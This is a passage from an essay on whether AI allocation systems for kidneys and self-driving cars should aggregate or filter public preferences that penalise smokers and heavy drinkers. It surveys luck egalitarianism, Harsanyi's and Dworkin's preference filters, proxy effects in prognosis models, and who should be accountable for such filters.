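Two ways of combining the same answers can favour saving different people, and neither result is more the public's view than the other. Suppose three voters each give a weight of 0.2 to saving a lawful pedestrian over a jaywalker, and a fourth, who feels strongly the other way, gives −1. A head count favours the lawful pedestrian by three to one. But the average weight is (0.2 + 0.2 + 0.2 − 1) / 4 = −0.1, so a car that used averages would save the jaywalker.

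Kevin Baum and Marija Slavkovik (2025) conclude in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment* that combining people's views only moves moral choices elsewhere, often where they are hard to see. This counts against the argument from openness, because a designer can hide a moral judgment in the wording of a question or the choice of an average as easily as in a deleted column. The regress also applies to both sides, since we can ask who chose the survey as well as who chose the filter.

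Leaving the answers unfiltered isn't neutral either. Seth Baum (2024) warns in *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics* that people could bias an AI system by manipulating the public values it draws on. An insurer that wanted to pay for fewer transplants could fund a campaign blaming drinkers for their illness, and a system that copied public opinion would reproduce the insurer's message. Removing the campaign's effects would require filtering the answers.

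Defenders' best reply is that choosing a question differs from vetoing an answer. Every survey needs some wording, and a researcher can choose it without knowing what people will say, whereas a designer who deletes the penalty for drinkers does so because of what people said. This difference is real but one of degree, because a researcher who has read earlier studies knows that offering a coin flip will probably reduce the penalty and that forcing a choice will increase it. Seth Baum notes that designers could select whichever measurement method gives the result they think better, and that would in effect be a veto.

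The charge that filtering puts designers' values in place of the public's is partly right. It is a good reason to require developers to justify and disclose their filters, but not to forbid filtering, because no system could follow that rule. A developer who removes the penalty for heavy drinkers should say so publicly and publish how many people wanted the penalty, the reason for removing it and the name of whoever can reverse the decision. The reason must be better than dislike of the result, and the developer must be willing to apply it even when it leads to an outcome the developer doesn't want. A developer who keeps the penalty should likewise publish whom it asked, what it asked them and how it combined their answers.

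## The case for keeping them because responsibility matters to justice

Someone can want an AI system to give heavy drinkers lower priority because they think it is just, regardless of how many people agree. If responsibility weakens a patient's claim, the system should take it into account even where most of the public would rather it didn't. Defenders of this position have to show that it is just to treat patients differently because of how they have lived, but their argument doesn't depend on who answered a survey or how a researcher worded it.

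### Luck and choice

Most arguments for giving lower priority to people responsible for their illness rely on luck egalitarianism, which grew out of a debate in the 1980s about what a fair society should make equal. In 1981 Ronald Dworkin distinguished *brute luck*, the results of risks a person didn't choose to take, from *option luck*, the results of deliberate gambles. In an essay for Boston Review, the economist John Roemer gives the example of a pedestrian hit by a truck, which is bad brute luck if the truck ran a red light at a crossing and bad option luck if the pedestrian was jaywalking. Dworkin thought that nobody should suffer for bad brute luck, but that option luck could justly leave one person with less than another.

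Gerald Cohen and Richard Arneson developed the idea in 1989. Cohen held that someone who could have avoided a disadvantage "has no claim to compensation" (quoted in Wikler 2005, *Personal and Social Responsibility for Health*). Arneson argued that people should have equal opportunities for welfare, which allows them to end up unequal through their own choices. He would provide glasses for someone born short-sighted, but he doubted that society owes anything to a person who knowingly took up a dangerous sport and went blind.

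Smoking and drinking are standard examples in this literature, but Wikler points out that its main contributors were not writing about health policy and mostly belong to the political left. They cared more about what society owes the unlucky than about penalizing the imprudent.

Lydia Tsiakiri's doctoral dissertation at Aarhus University, *Will Responsibility Save the Day?* (2025), defends applying the theory to health care. She supports moderate penalties when treatment is scarce and the patient's choices contributed to the illness, but accepts that other values, such as meeting basic needs, can limit these penalties. She defends only the principle and leaves aside how to find out who is responsible for what.

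### From refusing treatment to taxing cigarettes

People who agree that responsibility matters can still want very different penalties. The table compares two people who drank equally heavily, one of whom fell ill.

| Penalty | The drinker who falls ill | The drinker who stays well |
|---|---|---|
| Denial | Gets no treatment, at least at public expense | Loses nothing |
| Lower priority | Waits longer than other patients | Loses nothing |
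| Tie-break | Loses only to a patient who is otherwise equal | Loses nothing |
| Charge at treatment | Pays part of the cost | Loses nothing |
| Lifestyle contract | Has equal priority at first, and lower priority after refusing or breaking an agreement to change | Loses nothing |
| Tax in advance | Gets the same treatment as everyone else, after paying tax on each drink | Pays the same tax on each drink |

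*The social welfare function and individual responsibility* (Dolan and Tsuchiya, 2009) reports that Julian Le Grand argued in 1991 that people who have damaged their own health might deserve less from public services. This argument could justify any of these penalties except perhaps the tax, which doesn't change anyone's treatment.

Cappelen and Norheim (2005) argue in *Responsibility in health care* that luck egalitarians should prefer a tax on smoking to a penalty at the hospital. Two people who smoke the same amount have made the same choice, and if only one gets cancer, the difference between them is luck. The penalty falls only on the unlucky one. Suppose that 10 out of 100 smokers develop a disease that costs £50,000 to treat. If the patients have to pay, ten pay £50,000 each and ninety pay nothing. A tax that covers the same cost takes £5,000 from each of the hundred, and the hospital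 treats whoever falls ill.

This argument is convincing when a shortage of money limits treatment. A tax on tobacco removes much of the case for putting smokers later in the queue for, say, an expensive drug. But taxing alcohol doesn't increase the supply of kidneys, so hospitals still have to choose who gets one. Cappelen and Norheim's example leaves out this choice because it assumes that everyone gets the best available treatment. They also acknowledge that governments can't easily tax some risks, such as taking too little exercise.

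Feiring proposed lifestyle contracts, under which patients are judged by what they do after they first need care. *Prospective Intention-Based Lifestyle Contracts* (Feng-Gu, Everett and colleagues, 2021) reports a survey of 81 people in the United Kingdom about the idea. About 65% would lower the priority of patients who had broken several contracts, while 41% thought priority should depend on personal responsibility for the disease. The sample is small, but the gap suggests that some people who reject a penalty for past conduct would accept one after a warning.

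### An argument from self-defence

McMahan (2007), in *Justice and Liability in Organ Allocation*, defends lower priority for alcoholics without relying on a general theory of equality. He starts with self-defence. You may kill a man who runs at you with a meat cleaver if you have no other way to survive. But if a villain has drugged the man, who is watching helplessly as his own body attacks you, McMahan thinks that killing him would be like killing a bystander. An attacker is *liable* to defensive force, meaning that the force doesn't wrong him, only if he is morally responsible for the threat.

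In another hypothetical case, a reckless driver who is already first in line for a liver transplant hits a pedestrian and destroys her liver. A single liver then arrives that suits them both. McMahan would give it to the pedestrian, because the driver's recklessness forced the choice between their lives.

In the last case the driver crashes alone. The other patient needs a liver because a childhood blood transfusion infected her with hepatitis C. The driver has done nothing to her directly, but his recklessness has put him in competition with her for a liver she would otherwise have received. She is competing with him too, but she isn't responsible for needing a liver. McMahan concludes that she should come first. He applies the same reasoning to alcoholics, most of whom know that drinking can damage the liver.

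McMahan denies that this punishes anyone. A driver with no such rival for the organ keeps his claim to it, and if surgeons could divide the liver, both patients should probably get a part. The argument even favours a murderer whose hepatitis came from a childhood transfusion over a pleasant man who wrecked his own liver by driving recklessly. (McMahan's own intuition is that other considerations should decide that case for the pleasant man.)

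The move to the last case is doubtful. An attacker is liable because he threatens to violate someone's rights. Joining a waiting list threatens the hepatitis patient's rights only if she already has the stronger claim to the liver, which is what McMahan is trying to prove. Many people will still agree with him about the two patients, but they will be relying on a direct intuition about responsibility, and the comparison with self-defence adds little to that intuition.

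He also concedes that responsibility can't guide rationing in general, because nobody could collect the necessary facts about every patient's past or work out how much each choice contributed to an illness. If a hospital applied the rule only to alcoholics, they could fairly complain that overweight patients who need a heart face no similar penalty.

### When lower priority is discrimination

Albertsen (2023), in *Discrimination Based on Personal Responsibility*, examines whether giving lower priority to people responsible for their illness wrongfully discriminates against them. On one influential account, group discrimination has to target a *socially salient group*, meaning one whose membership affects how people treat each other in many areas of life, as race does. Albertsen argues that people responsible for their illness are not such a group. A person may be responsible for their bad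 teeth but not for their injuries from a car crash, and a smoker would lose priority only for an illness caused by smoking they were responsible for.

On other accounts, discrimination is wrong because it is disrespectful. Albertsen replies that a rule covering hikers, smokers and road cyclists alike need not express contempt for any of them. It could even show respect for their ability to make their own decisions.

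His defence assumes that people have had roughly equal opportunities to look after their health, that the health system can tell who is responsible, and that the rule covers every kind of risky conduct. He expects that poorly implemented policies in unequal societies would be harmful and disrespectful discrimination. A kidney program that penalises drinking but ignores dangerous sports would violate the third assumption, even in an equal society.

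### Comparing people with others like them

Roemer's method tries to deal with unequal opportunities by comparing people only with others in similar circumstances. A society first lists the circumstances beyond people's control that affect whether they smoke, such as age, ethnicity, gender and occupation. It then divides people into *types* who share those circumstances, and ranks the members of each type by how long they have smoked. Someone's responsibility depends only on their rank within their type.

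In Roemer's example, the median 60-year-old white female college professor has smoked for 8 years and the median 60-year-old Black male steelworker for 30. Roemer holds that nobody is responsible for what is typical of their type, so he treats these two smokers as equally responsible. If society pays for all of the professor's lung cancer treatment, it should pay for all of the steelworker's. The same applies to a professor and a steelworker who have each smoked for longer than 80% of their type.

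Roemer's method can reverse an ordinary judgment about who is more to blame. If a professor has smoked for 12 years and a steelworker for 25, a rule based on years would give the steelworker lower priority. On Roemer's method the professor is more responsible, because she has smoked for longer than is typical of her type and he has smoked for less time than is typical of his. If every steelworker smoked for 30 years, Roemer would say that not smoking was never a real option for them.

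The method is precise enough to program, and Roemer (2024) calls it an algorithm in *Epistemological Issues in the Theory of Equality of Opportunity*. But it treats anything missing from the list of circumstances as choice. Roemer's example is susceptibility to nicotine addiction, which should be on the list but which doctors could not measure when he wrote the essay. Without it, the method overstates how responsible people are if they get addicted easily.

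Wikler objects that people who disagree about responsibility will also disagree about the list. He also doubts that society could decide how finely to divide people into types. If each type included only people in identical circumstances, it would have so few members, and they would behave so similarly, that no one would stand out as unusually careless.

A hospital that used Roemer's method would need to know each patient's ethnicity and gender. Respondents in the kidney exchange study generally did not accept race as a basis for priority, but Roemer would use it to protect patients from unfair blame. A designer who deleted race from the data to prevent discrimination would also remove that protection.

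### Harshness, hardship and prying

The best-known criticism of luck egalitarianism is that it abandons people who make mistakes. Elizabeth Anderson made this criticism in 1999. Tsiakiri illustrates it with Marc Fleurbaey's story of Bert, who rides his motorbike without a helmet because he likes the wind in his hair. He crashes, has no insurance, and will die without an operation he can't afford. If Bert has no claim on anyone because he could have avoided the injury, the hospital is allowed to let him die.

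Luck egalitarians usually reply that responsibility is one value among several, and that society can also guarantee everyone a minimum of care or give extra weight to the worst off. This is a good reply in Bert's case, since the hospital can save him without letting another patient die. It helps less when two patients need one organ, because one of them will go without it under any rule. A longer wait is a moderate penalty for someone who needs a new hip, but it could kill a patient whose liver is failing.

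Addiction and poverty raise a different problem, because they weaken people's control over what they do. McMahan replies that many alcoholics stop drinking, and that most could stop if they knew that one more drink would kill them at once, so they keep some control and are still partly responsible. That supports a smaller penalty at most, which would have made little difference in the kidney exchange simulation.

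Wikler cites research showing that childhood poverty strongly predicts unhealthy habits. He also cites a study in which the leading risky behaviours explained only about 15% of the difference in health between social groups, although other researchers give higher figures. Cappelen and Norheim favour holding people responsible, but they admit that calling unhealthy behaviour freely chosen can be misleading when it is more common among the poor.

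The philosopher Elizabeth Shaw adds that real policies tend to penalise the wrong people. In *Moral Responsibility Scepticism, Epistemic Considerations and Responsibility for Health* (Shaw, 2024), she compares smoking and heavy drinking with skiing and horse-riding. A skiing holiday takes planning, and skiers are often richer and better informed than smokers. If anyone is responsible for risking their health, skiers are good candidates, but policies target habits associated with poverty. Exempting skiers is arbitrary, but penalising them as well would be intrusive and politically hopeless. Albertsen's requirement to cover all risky conduct avoids the arbitrariness but makes the policy much harder to carry out.

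Any penalty at the hospital also requires somebody to find out how the patient has lived. Cappelen and Norheim worry that doctors would have to investigate the people they are supposed to care for, and that patients would have a reason to lie about their drinking. A tax avoids this because the shop collects it. Lifestyle contracts could make the investigation more intrusive. Feng-Gu and colleagues describe wearable devices that measure alcohol through the skin and recognise the hand movements of smoking. These could be more reliable than a doctor's questions, but they would involve monitoring patients in their daily lives.

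### Doubts about free will

Shaw's main objection applies even to a rich, well-informed patient with no addiction. She argues that causing an outcome does not by itself make you liable for its consequences. Suppose that Bob doesn't fasten his seatbelt, skids on ice and suffers a severe brain injury. He made the choice, but few people would conclude that he should die for it. Shaw thinks a luck egalitarian who wants to hold people liable must also claim that they *deserve* the penalty. This requires that the patient was morally responsible, the conduct was wrong, and the penalty is proportionate.

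She doubts all three. Philosophers have never agreed on whether anyone has the kind of free will that would make them deserve to suffer. It is also unclear whether people who damage their own health do something morally wrong, since they mostly hurt themselves. Criminal courts require proof beyond reasonable doubt before punishing anyone, and Shaw thinks a health system should be similarly confident before imposing a serious penalty. Small doubts also add up. If you are 80% sure of each of the three claims, and they are independent, you should be only about 51% sure that all three are true (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8).

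Defenders can answer that a court can acquit a defendant without harming anyone else, whereas a hospital that gives its only liver to one patient denies it to another. If the hospital ignores responsibility, the patient who was less likely to be to blame may die. Shaw rejects this argument for using responsibility to break ties, mainly because blame would stigmatise patients when they are most vulnerable and could make others distrust the health system. A hospital could reduce the stigma by hiding the tie-break in its software, but then nobody outside could challenge the rule. Shaw leaves room for very minor burdens and finds cigarette taxes less objectionable, so in practice her position is close to Cappelen and Norheim's.

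### Whether to share misfortune

Wikler would give responsibility only a minor role in health policy even if we could measure it. He thinks people should share the burden of illness, however it came about. Everyone benefits when a doctor's first response to a sick person is sympathy, and that sympathy would weaken if the doctor first had to judge the patient's past. He also thinks it very unlikely that the threat of losing treatment would deter people from taking risks.

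This is a strong argument against refusing treatment but a weaker one against using responsibility as a tie-break. A health system can pay for everyone's care and still have only one liver for two patients with equal need. A lottery would share the risk between them, but someone who thinks responsibility matters will ask why the patient infected in childhood should have no better chance than the drinker. Wikler would have to answer that they need the liver equally. People can agree on all the facts about the two patients and still disagree about who should get it.

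### Putting desert into a single formula

A designer who wants to use responsibility has to decide where to put it in the objective. Dolan and Tsuchiya put it in a weight, α, for people who have not looked after their health, and keep aversion to inequality separate. To estimate α, they ask about two groups in equal health, so that inequality can't affect the answer. If someone thinks that saving p people from the careless group is as good as saving q from the careful one, then

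α ≈ q / (p + q)

For example, a person who sees saving 100 careless people as equal to saving 80 careful ones has an α of 80/180, or about 0.44. The careful group gets the remaining 0.56.

Kaplow and Shavell (2001), in *Any Non-welfarist Method of Policy Assessment Violates the Pareto Principle*, proved that any scoring rule that gives weight to something besides people's welfare, such as responsibility, will sometimes rank one outcome above another that is better for everyone. This violates the *Pareto principle*, which says that if everyone is better off in one outcome than in another, we should prefer it.

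The proof starts with two outcomes, x and y, that are equally good for every person. The rule scores x higher because people in x get what they deserve. Everyone in y then gets a little more of something they all want. If small changes in that good make only small changes to the score, a condition Kaplow and Shavell (2004) state in their reply to critics, then a small enough improvement leaves x ahead. The rule therefore picks x, although everyone would be better off in the improved version of y.

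In an invented example, a government is considering a campaign against heavy drinking. Ann drinks lightly whatever happens, while Ben drinks heavily unless the campaign goes ahead. Welfare is the number of healthy years, and the weights are the ones used for the two kidney patients, 0.4 for a heavy drinker and 0.6 for a light drinker.

| Policy | Ann's years | Ben's years | Weights (Ann, Ben) | W |
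|---|---|---|---|---|
| No campaign | 10 | 8 | 0.6, 0.4 | 9.2 |
| Campaign | 10.1 | 8.1 | 0.5, 0.5 | 9.1 |

The campaign makes both of them healthier, but it lowers the formula's score because Ben's smaller number of years counts for more once he drinks lightly.

A program that only chooses between patients doesn't have this problem. Their pasts are the same whoever gets the kidney, so the weights stay fixed, and W rises whenever both patients gain. The problem can arise if someone uses the formula to compare policies that change how people behave, or adds a separate bonus for outcomes in which people get what they deserve. For instance, assessing patients' pasts costs money, and a large enough bonus would justify the expense even if it left every patient with less treatment.

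Marc Fleurbaey, Bertil Tungodden and Howard Chang questioned whether the result holds without strong assumptions about how a society ranks outcomes. Kaplow and Shavell replied that their critics had conceded the main point, that a society using such a principle may run into the conflict. A designer can avoid the conflict by first discarding any option that is worse for everyone than another available option, then considering desert. This makes choices less consistent, because the choice between two options can depend on whether a third is available.

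### Why this position needs its own filter

A luck egalitarian can't build the public's answers into an AI system unchanged. The kidney exchange program gave every patient who had five drinks a day the same penalty, regardless of whether they were addicted or knew the risk. McMahan thinks responsibility requires foresight. If scientists discovered that broccoli causes liver disease, nobody would blame the patients who had eaten a lot of it. A just program would have to drop the penalty for patients who could not have known the danger, reduce it for those with little control, and compare the rest with people in similar circumstances. It would also have to remove any part of the penalty that came from dislike of drinkers.

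The British weights for non-smokers need similar corrections. Respondents rated the responsibility of smokers in general, and Roemer would say that a single rating ignores the difference between the professor and the steelworker. The corrected penalty might be small and apply to few patients, and the designer would have chosen most of the numbers behind it.

People who would keep the preference because they consider it just are therefore choosing which of the public's answers to accept, as their opponents do, and they too must defend how they choose. They may also have to support giving lower priority to patients responsible for their illness where the majority rejects doing so, as it did in most countries in the heart surgery survey.

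## The case for filtering them out before aggregation

Opponents of giving smokers and heavy drinkers lower priority would remove that preference before a program combines people's answers, however many people hold it. This argument grew out of a dispute about utilitarianism, the view that the best outcome is the one with the greatest total welfare. Chang cites a case from the philosopher Bernard Williams, in which a prejudiced majority finds the presence of a small minority disagreeable. If the majority's discomfort counts as a loss of welfare, a large enough majority could justify removing the minority. In *Ethical theory and utilitarianism*, Hare defended utilitarianism mainly by setting aside highly unusual cases. Chang answers that such a case doesn't require extraordinary hatred, because a high enough ratio of prejudiced people to victims has the same effect.

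Rationing routinely produces ratios like that. Suppose that giving a kidney to a heavy drinker would produce two more years of healthy life than giving it to a lighter drinker, but 50 million adults would each be slightly pleased to see the lighter drinker get it. Their combined pleasure outweighs the two years if it is worth more than about 1.3 seconds of healthy life to each of them, so the total can go against the heavy drinker even if nobody hates drinkers.

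A designer who wants to prevent this can remove a preference before aggregation, or count every preference and then block certain results. Robert Goodin's essay *Laundering Preferences* (1986), which Chang cites, distinguishes these as input filters and output filters. A hospital with an output filter might aggregate all the answers and then forbid any rule that ranks patients by past drinking. But the preference would still be in the total, and a program could partly satisfy it in other ways, such as giving lower priority to patients from districts with high alcohol sales. An input filter avoids this, but the designer needs a test for which preferences to remove.

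### Excluding malice

One well-known test comes from an economist who strongly favoured aggregation. In *Morality and the theory of rational behaviour* (1977), John Harsanyi defines social utility as the average of everyone's utility:

W = (U₁ + U₂ + … + Uₙ) / n

Here Uᵢ represents person i's preferences. Harsanyi then excludes "all clearly antisocial preferences", such as sadism, envy, resentment and malice. He thinks our duties to other people rest on goodwill and sympathy, and goodwill towards one person can't oblige us to help them hurt another out of malice. A malicious person still belongs to the moral community, and their other preferences still count.

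Harsanyi's test excludes the view that smokers should wait longer for treatment if someone holds it because they enjoy seeing smokers suffer. The test keeps the view if they sincerely think the longer wait is fair because smokers helped cause their own illness. Resentment is harder to classify. A taxpayer who is angry about paying for smokers' treatment may both resent smokers and have a view about fairness, and Harsanyi gives no rule for mixed motives.

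The test is also hard to use because the choices in the kidney study don't show anyone's motive. A new survey could ask for reasons, but few people would admit to malice.

The rest of Harsanyi's theory supports the fairness view less than this test suggests. He separates personal preferences, which guide everyday life, from moral preferences, which people have when they force themselves to be impartial. Only personal preferences enter the average. To find out what you would prefer morally, you imagine that you are equally likely to be anyone affected. Suppose a hospital can treat only one of two patients, one of whom smokes, and the treatment would give either of them 8 more healthy years. You can expect 4 years whether the hospital flips a coin or always treats the non-smoker, because either way you have a half chance of being the patient it treats. Responsibility in itself therefore gives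 you no reason to want the rule against smokers. You would have a reason only if the rule deterred smoking or the treatment worked better for non-smokers.

Harsanyi later widened the filter in a note in *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods* (1992), which excludes all external preferences from social utility, including sincere views about fairness.

### Correcting false beliefs

Harsanyi also corrects preferences that rest on mistakes. He distinguishes the preferences people show in their behaviour from their *true preferences*, the ones they would have if they knew all the relevant facts, reasoned as carefully as possible and were calm. In the 1992 paper he calls a similar idea *informed preferences* and gives the example of Ron, who has pneumonia and wants medicine B because he wrongly thinks it works better than medicine A. Ron's informed preference is for A, which he would choose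 if he knew the medical facts.

Some people may want smokers to wait longer because they overestimate how easily smokers can quit, and others because they think a treatment does smokers little good even when it works about as well for them as for anyone else. In the British experiment on sharing health, the estimated penalty almost vanished for people who rated smokers' responsibility at 6 out of 10 instead of 9. If learning about nicotine addiction lowered someone's rating that far, most of their penalty might disappear too, though the researchers didn't test this.

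Harsanyi's account of addiction gives respondents a reason to lower their ratings. If an addict has decided after careful thought to quit, and shows it by seeking medical help, Harsanyi treats quitting as their real preference even if they keep relapsing. On this account, a smoker who has tried to quit several times has not simply chosen to go on smoking. Harsanyi also thinks we are free not to support what harms a person, and that nobody has to buy an alcoholic another drink. But that doesn't justify withholding a kidney from the drinker, because a transplant is in the drinker's interest.

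A test for false beliefs leaves many responsibility-sensitive preferences in place. Someone can understand addiction, know the success rates of surgery and still think that smokers are partly responsible and should wait. Designers also can't look up what a respondent would think if they were better informed. Harsanyi accepts that we have to judge this by the best information we have, which may be wrong. Two designers could therefore correct the same answer differently.

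Ron's case is also unusually easy, because everybody agrees that he wants to get better. Whether an addicted smoker "could have stopped" is partly philosophical. A designer who adjusts the survey to fit their own answer is filtering out a moral view while calling it a factual correction. It would be safer to give respondents the facts about addiction and prognosis and ask them again.

### Counting only what people want for themselves

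A designer who uses Dworkin's much broader test ignores all external preferences. As BLTC Research explains, Dworkin thinks that people have a right to equal consideration when society distributes goods, and that counting external preferences would count some claims twice.

Suppose two patients, one of whom drinks less than the other, want the same kidney equally, and each patient's wish counts for 10. Three onlookers want the lighter drinker to have it, and each of their wishes counts for 1. The lighter drinker wins 13 to 10 only because the total includes the onlookers' wishes.

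Removing the public's penalty makes each patient's claim count once, while adding a penalty makes one patient's claim count for less than another's. Opponents of the penalty can cite this difference when told that a designer who removes the public's penalty takes as much power as one who adds a penalty of their own.

The table shows how the three tests treat different reasons for thinking that smokers should wait longer.

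| Reason | Harsanyi's test for malice | Belief test | Dworkin's test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enjoying smokers' suffering | Removed | Kept | Removed |
| A sincere view that it is fair | Kept | Kept | Removed |
| A false belief that smokers can easily quit | Kept | Corrected | Removed |
| A false belief that treatment doesn't help smokers | Kept | Corrected | Removed |
| Hoping to get treatment sooner oneself | Kept | Kept | Kept |

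A serious drawback of Dworkin's test is that it leaves the designer with nothing to aggregate. Every answer about which stranger to save is an external preference, so the test removes all 8,092 choices in the kidney study, including those about age and cancer. It also removes every decision in the Moral Machine study, including those that favor saving more lives, a preference few people would want to give up.

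Defenders of the test can reply that the surveys asked the wrong question, and that a designer should instead find out what the people at risk want for themselves and count each of them equally. If a car can save either three people or two, and all five want equally strongly to live, the wishes of the three outweigh those of the two. This restores the preference for saving more lives without using anyone's opinion of strangers. It doesn't restore the penalty for drinking, because the heavy drinker may want the kidney just as much as the lighter drinker. It might restore some of the preference for younger patients, who usually have more years to gain.

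For this to work, the designer has to add up what each person stands to gain or lose rather than count votes. Suppose nine light drinkers and one heavy drinker need the same kidney. A lottery gives each of them a 10% chance. Excluding the heavy drinker raises the other nine to 11.1% each, so all nine have a selfish reason to vote for it, and they would win by nine to one. But their gains of about 1.1 percentage points each add up to 10, exactly what the heavy drinker loses, so adding up the stakes produces a tie.

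This is a good reply, but it means no longer using the surveys. Instead of following the public's view of who should get a kidney, the system would combine people's wishes about their own lives, using a theory that treats their claims as equal. Anyone who wanted the public's view to guide the system will see this as replacing the aggregation of public values rather than filtering it.

A narrower version of the test would remove only external preferences that treat some people as worth less than others. It would keep the preference for saving more lives, which treats everyone alike, and remove a preference for one race over another. But it doesn't settle whether to remove the preference for giving smokers lower priority. Supporters say this preference holds smokers responsible for their choices and is compatible with equal respect, while opponents say it treats smokers' lives as less important.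 The designer would have to decide who is right before applying the test.

The designer could also treat the answers as moral judgments. A respondent who gives the kidney to the lighter drinker is then giving an opinion about what is right, not making a request, and she might be mistaken. If 70 people favour the lighter drinker and 30 the heavy drinker, that is some evidence about what is right, but its strength depends on what the respondents knew and how carefully they thought. The designer can decide that the 70 are wrong without leaving anyone's wishes unmet.

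### What a survey answer measures

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues similarly distinguish three kinds of preference. *Welfare preferences* are about outcomes for one's own life. *All-things-considered preferences* are about what is best overall, including morally. *Elicited preferences* are whatever a particular method collects. For example, most users might say they would enjoy a chatbot that can write copyrighted stories. Adding up their answers could measure that enjoyment, but it couldn't show whether the chatbot should write the stories, because the answers leave out the copyright holders' claims. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues conclude that elicited preferences are only information about what we care about.

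The respondents were not competing for the kidney, so their choices are elicited preferences but not welfare preferences. They may not be all-things-considered preferences either, since respondents answered quickly and couldn't choose equal treatment. The sum of their answers might therefore measure neither welfare nor the public's considered moral view.

Researchers still sometimes treat such answers as if they measured welfare. Wojtowicz and colleagues use a set of kidney-allocation choices in which one of the five facts about each patient concerns obesity. They estimate each respondent's utility from that person's choices, and their utilitarian method maximises the total. If a respondent tends to pass over obese patients, the method counts the respondent as better off whenever the system passes one over. The total excludes the patient's own loss because it covers only the respondents.

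To justify adding up utilities, Wojtowicz and colleagues cite a theorem that Harsanyi published in 1955. He assumed that each person has consistent preferences about risky outcomes, that society's preferences are consistent in the same way, and that society agrees with its members whenever they all agree. He proved from these assumptions that social utility must be a weighted sum of individual utilities. *Harsanyi Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* discusses what the philosopher John Broome calls the standard objection, that the sum may not support utilitarianism unless its numbers have some connection with well-being. Numbers fitted to choices between strangers have little to do with the respondent's own well-being, so the theorem is no reason to think that maximising their sum makes people better off.

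Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest other ways to combine answers, such as choosing respondents from the people most directly affected or giving all the weight to the person with the strongest objection. These could protect people from a majority that knows little about their lives, but they help less when two patients need the same kidney. If a heavy drinker would die under a rule that gives heavier drinkers lower priority, and a lighter drinker would die without it, the first patient's objection to the rule is as strong as the second's objection to dropping it.

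### Removing drinking from the kidney scores

A designer who decides to filter out drinking still has to choose how to do it. Freedman and colleagues published a score for each of their eight kinds of patient, which makes it possible to work through an example. The simplest method gives patients who differ only in drinking the same score, halfway between their original ones. Only the ratios between these scores matter, so the natural halfway point is the *geometric mean*, the square root of the two scores multiplied together. For 30-year-olds with no other major health problems, it is

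√(1.000 × 0.103) ≈ 0.32

| Patient | Original score, 1 drink a month | Original score, 5 drinks a day | Filtered score for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30, no other problems | 1.000 | 0.103 | 0.32 |
| 30, skin cancer in remission | 0.236 | 0.036 | 0.092 |
| 70, no other problems | 0.070 | 0.011 | 0.028 |
| 70, skin cancer in remission | 0.024 | 0.003 | 0.008 |

The filter changes some comparisons between patients who differ in more than drinking. With the original scores, a healthy 30-year-old heavy drinker ranked below a 30-year-old light drinker with skin cancer in remission, and the model predicted about a 30% chance that a respondent would choose the heavy drinker. With the filtered scores, the heavy drinker ranks higher, and the same formula gives 78%. The light drinker would now lose a tie they would previously have won.

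That patient has a reasonable complaint. The survey didn't present either of the remaining attributes, age and cancer, as the patient's choice. The filtered program therefore lowers people's priority for bad luck but not for their conduct, which is close to the opposite of what a luck egalitarian would want.

Age still has its full effect. A healthy 30-year-old's filtered score is about 11 times that of a healthy 70-year-old, so a designer who removes only drinking has also chosen to keep age. There may be a good reason to keep it, such as the extra years a younger patient stands to gain. But respondents may also have thought that older people matter less, and the German guidelines for self-driving cars forbid any use of age. If the designer averages out age as well, only two scores remain, 0.095 for patients without cancer and 0.027 for those with it. Applying Dworkin's test would remove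 that difference too, and every patient would have the same score.

The exact method of filtering matters less than the choice of what to filter. Instead of averaging the light and heavy drinkers' scores, the designer could give everyone the light drinker's score, or everyone the heavy drinker's. Both methods put the four remaining kinds of patient in the same order as the averages do, and in the original simulations the order of the scores had far more effect than their size. A more cautious designer could keep only the 12 of the 28 pairs in which both patients drank the same amount. That leaves 3,468 choices, none of which required respondents to weigh one patient's drinking against another's.

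### How drinking can return through prognosis

Removing drinking from the scores doesn't remove its effects from a patient's medical records. Suppose the designer multiplies each patient's filtered score by the number of years a transplant is likely to add. Two 30-year-olds with no other major health problems both have a score of 0.32. A model trained on hospital records predicts 12 extra years for the light drinker and 11 for the heavy drinker, perhaps because of early liver damage. The totals are 3.84 and 3.52. Since the program uses these totals to break ties, the predicted difference of one year is enough to give the light drinker the kidney, just as the original penalty was.

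Using heavy drinking to predict how much a transplant would help can be legitimate, because prognosis and responsibility are different reasons for ranking patients. The designer could check whether responsibility is affecting the ranking by comparing a heavy drinker with someone whose equally poor outlook comes from an inherited condition. If the program gives both patients the same priority, drinking counts only as evidence of the transplant's likely benefit. If it ranks the heavy drinker lower, it is again penalizing conduct.

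The comparison depends on accurate predictions. If doctors used to give heavy drinkers less follow-up care, those patients probably did worse as a result, and a model trained on their records would predict poor outcomes for heavy drinkers because of that past neglect. Even if the designer deletes drinking from the data, missed appointments or an address could serve as a proxy for it. Similarly, Freedman and colleagues left race out of their patient descriptions but acknowledge that subtler forms of bias could remain.

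A designer could leave everything related to drinking out of the predictions as well, but that would make them less accurate, and some kidneys would go to patients who benefit less. One compromise is to count prognosis only when the predicted difference is large, say more than two years. The two 30-year-olds would then enter a lottery, while a heavy drinker with severe liver damage could still lose to a patient with a much better outlook.

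### What a defensible filter has to state

A filter needs a test that gives the same result whoever applies it. One such test is that two patients who differ only in past drinking must have the same score. Anyone with access to the program can check this by changing a patient's drinking history and running it again. An instruction to "remove prejudice" doesn't meet this standard, because engineers will disagree about what counts as prejudice.

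The designer's reason for filtering also has to support the test for which preferences to remove. If the objection is that respondents were wrong about addiction, the remedy is to inform them and repeat the survey, since some would probably still want the penalty. If the objection is that strangers' opinions should never reduce a patient's claim, the filter also has to remove preferences about age and cancer, unless the designer has separate grounds for using them. If the objection is that some respondents dislike drinkers, it justifies removing only the answers that express that dislike, and the kidney data don't show which answers do.

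The filter's scope should also be explicit. A rule about drinking before diagnosis doesn't settle how to treat smokers, people who drink after a transplant, or predictions that use a patient's drinking history. The filter should specify whether patients can waive its protection. In Chang's liberal theory, fairness principles apply only when they protect someone willing to invoke them, so a heavy drinker who wanted the other patient to have the kidney could waive that protection.

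Finally, someone has to be accountable for the filter. Wojtowicz and colleagues observe that such settings "concentrate power in whoever sets them", and that developers already make similar choices implicitly in ordinary chatbot training when they decide whose feedback to collect. In a transplant network, the committee that sets the allocation rules should be responsible, rather than an engineer at the software supplier, because the committee can hear from a patient who missed out on a kidney because of the filter and has the authority to change the rule.

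## The case for letting the public set the filter

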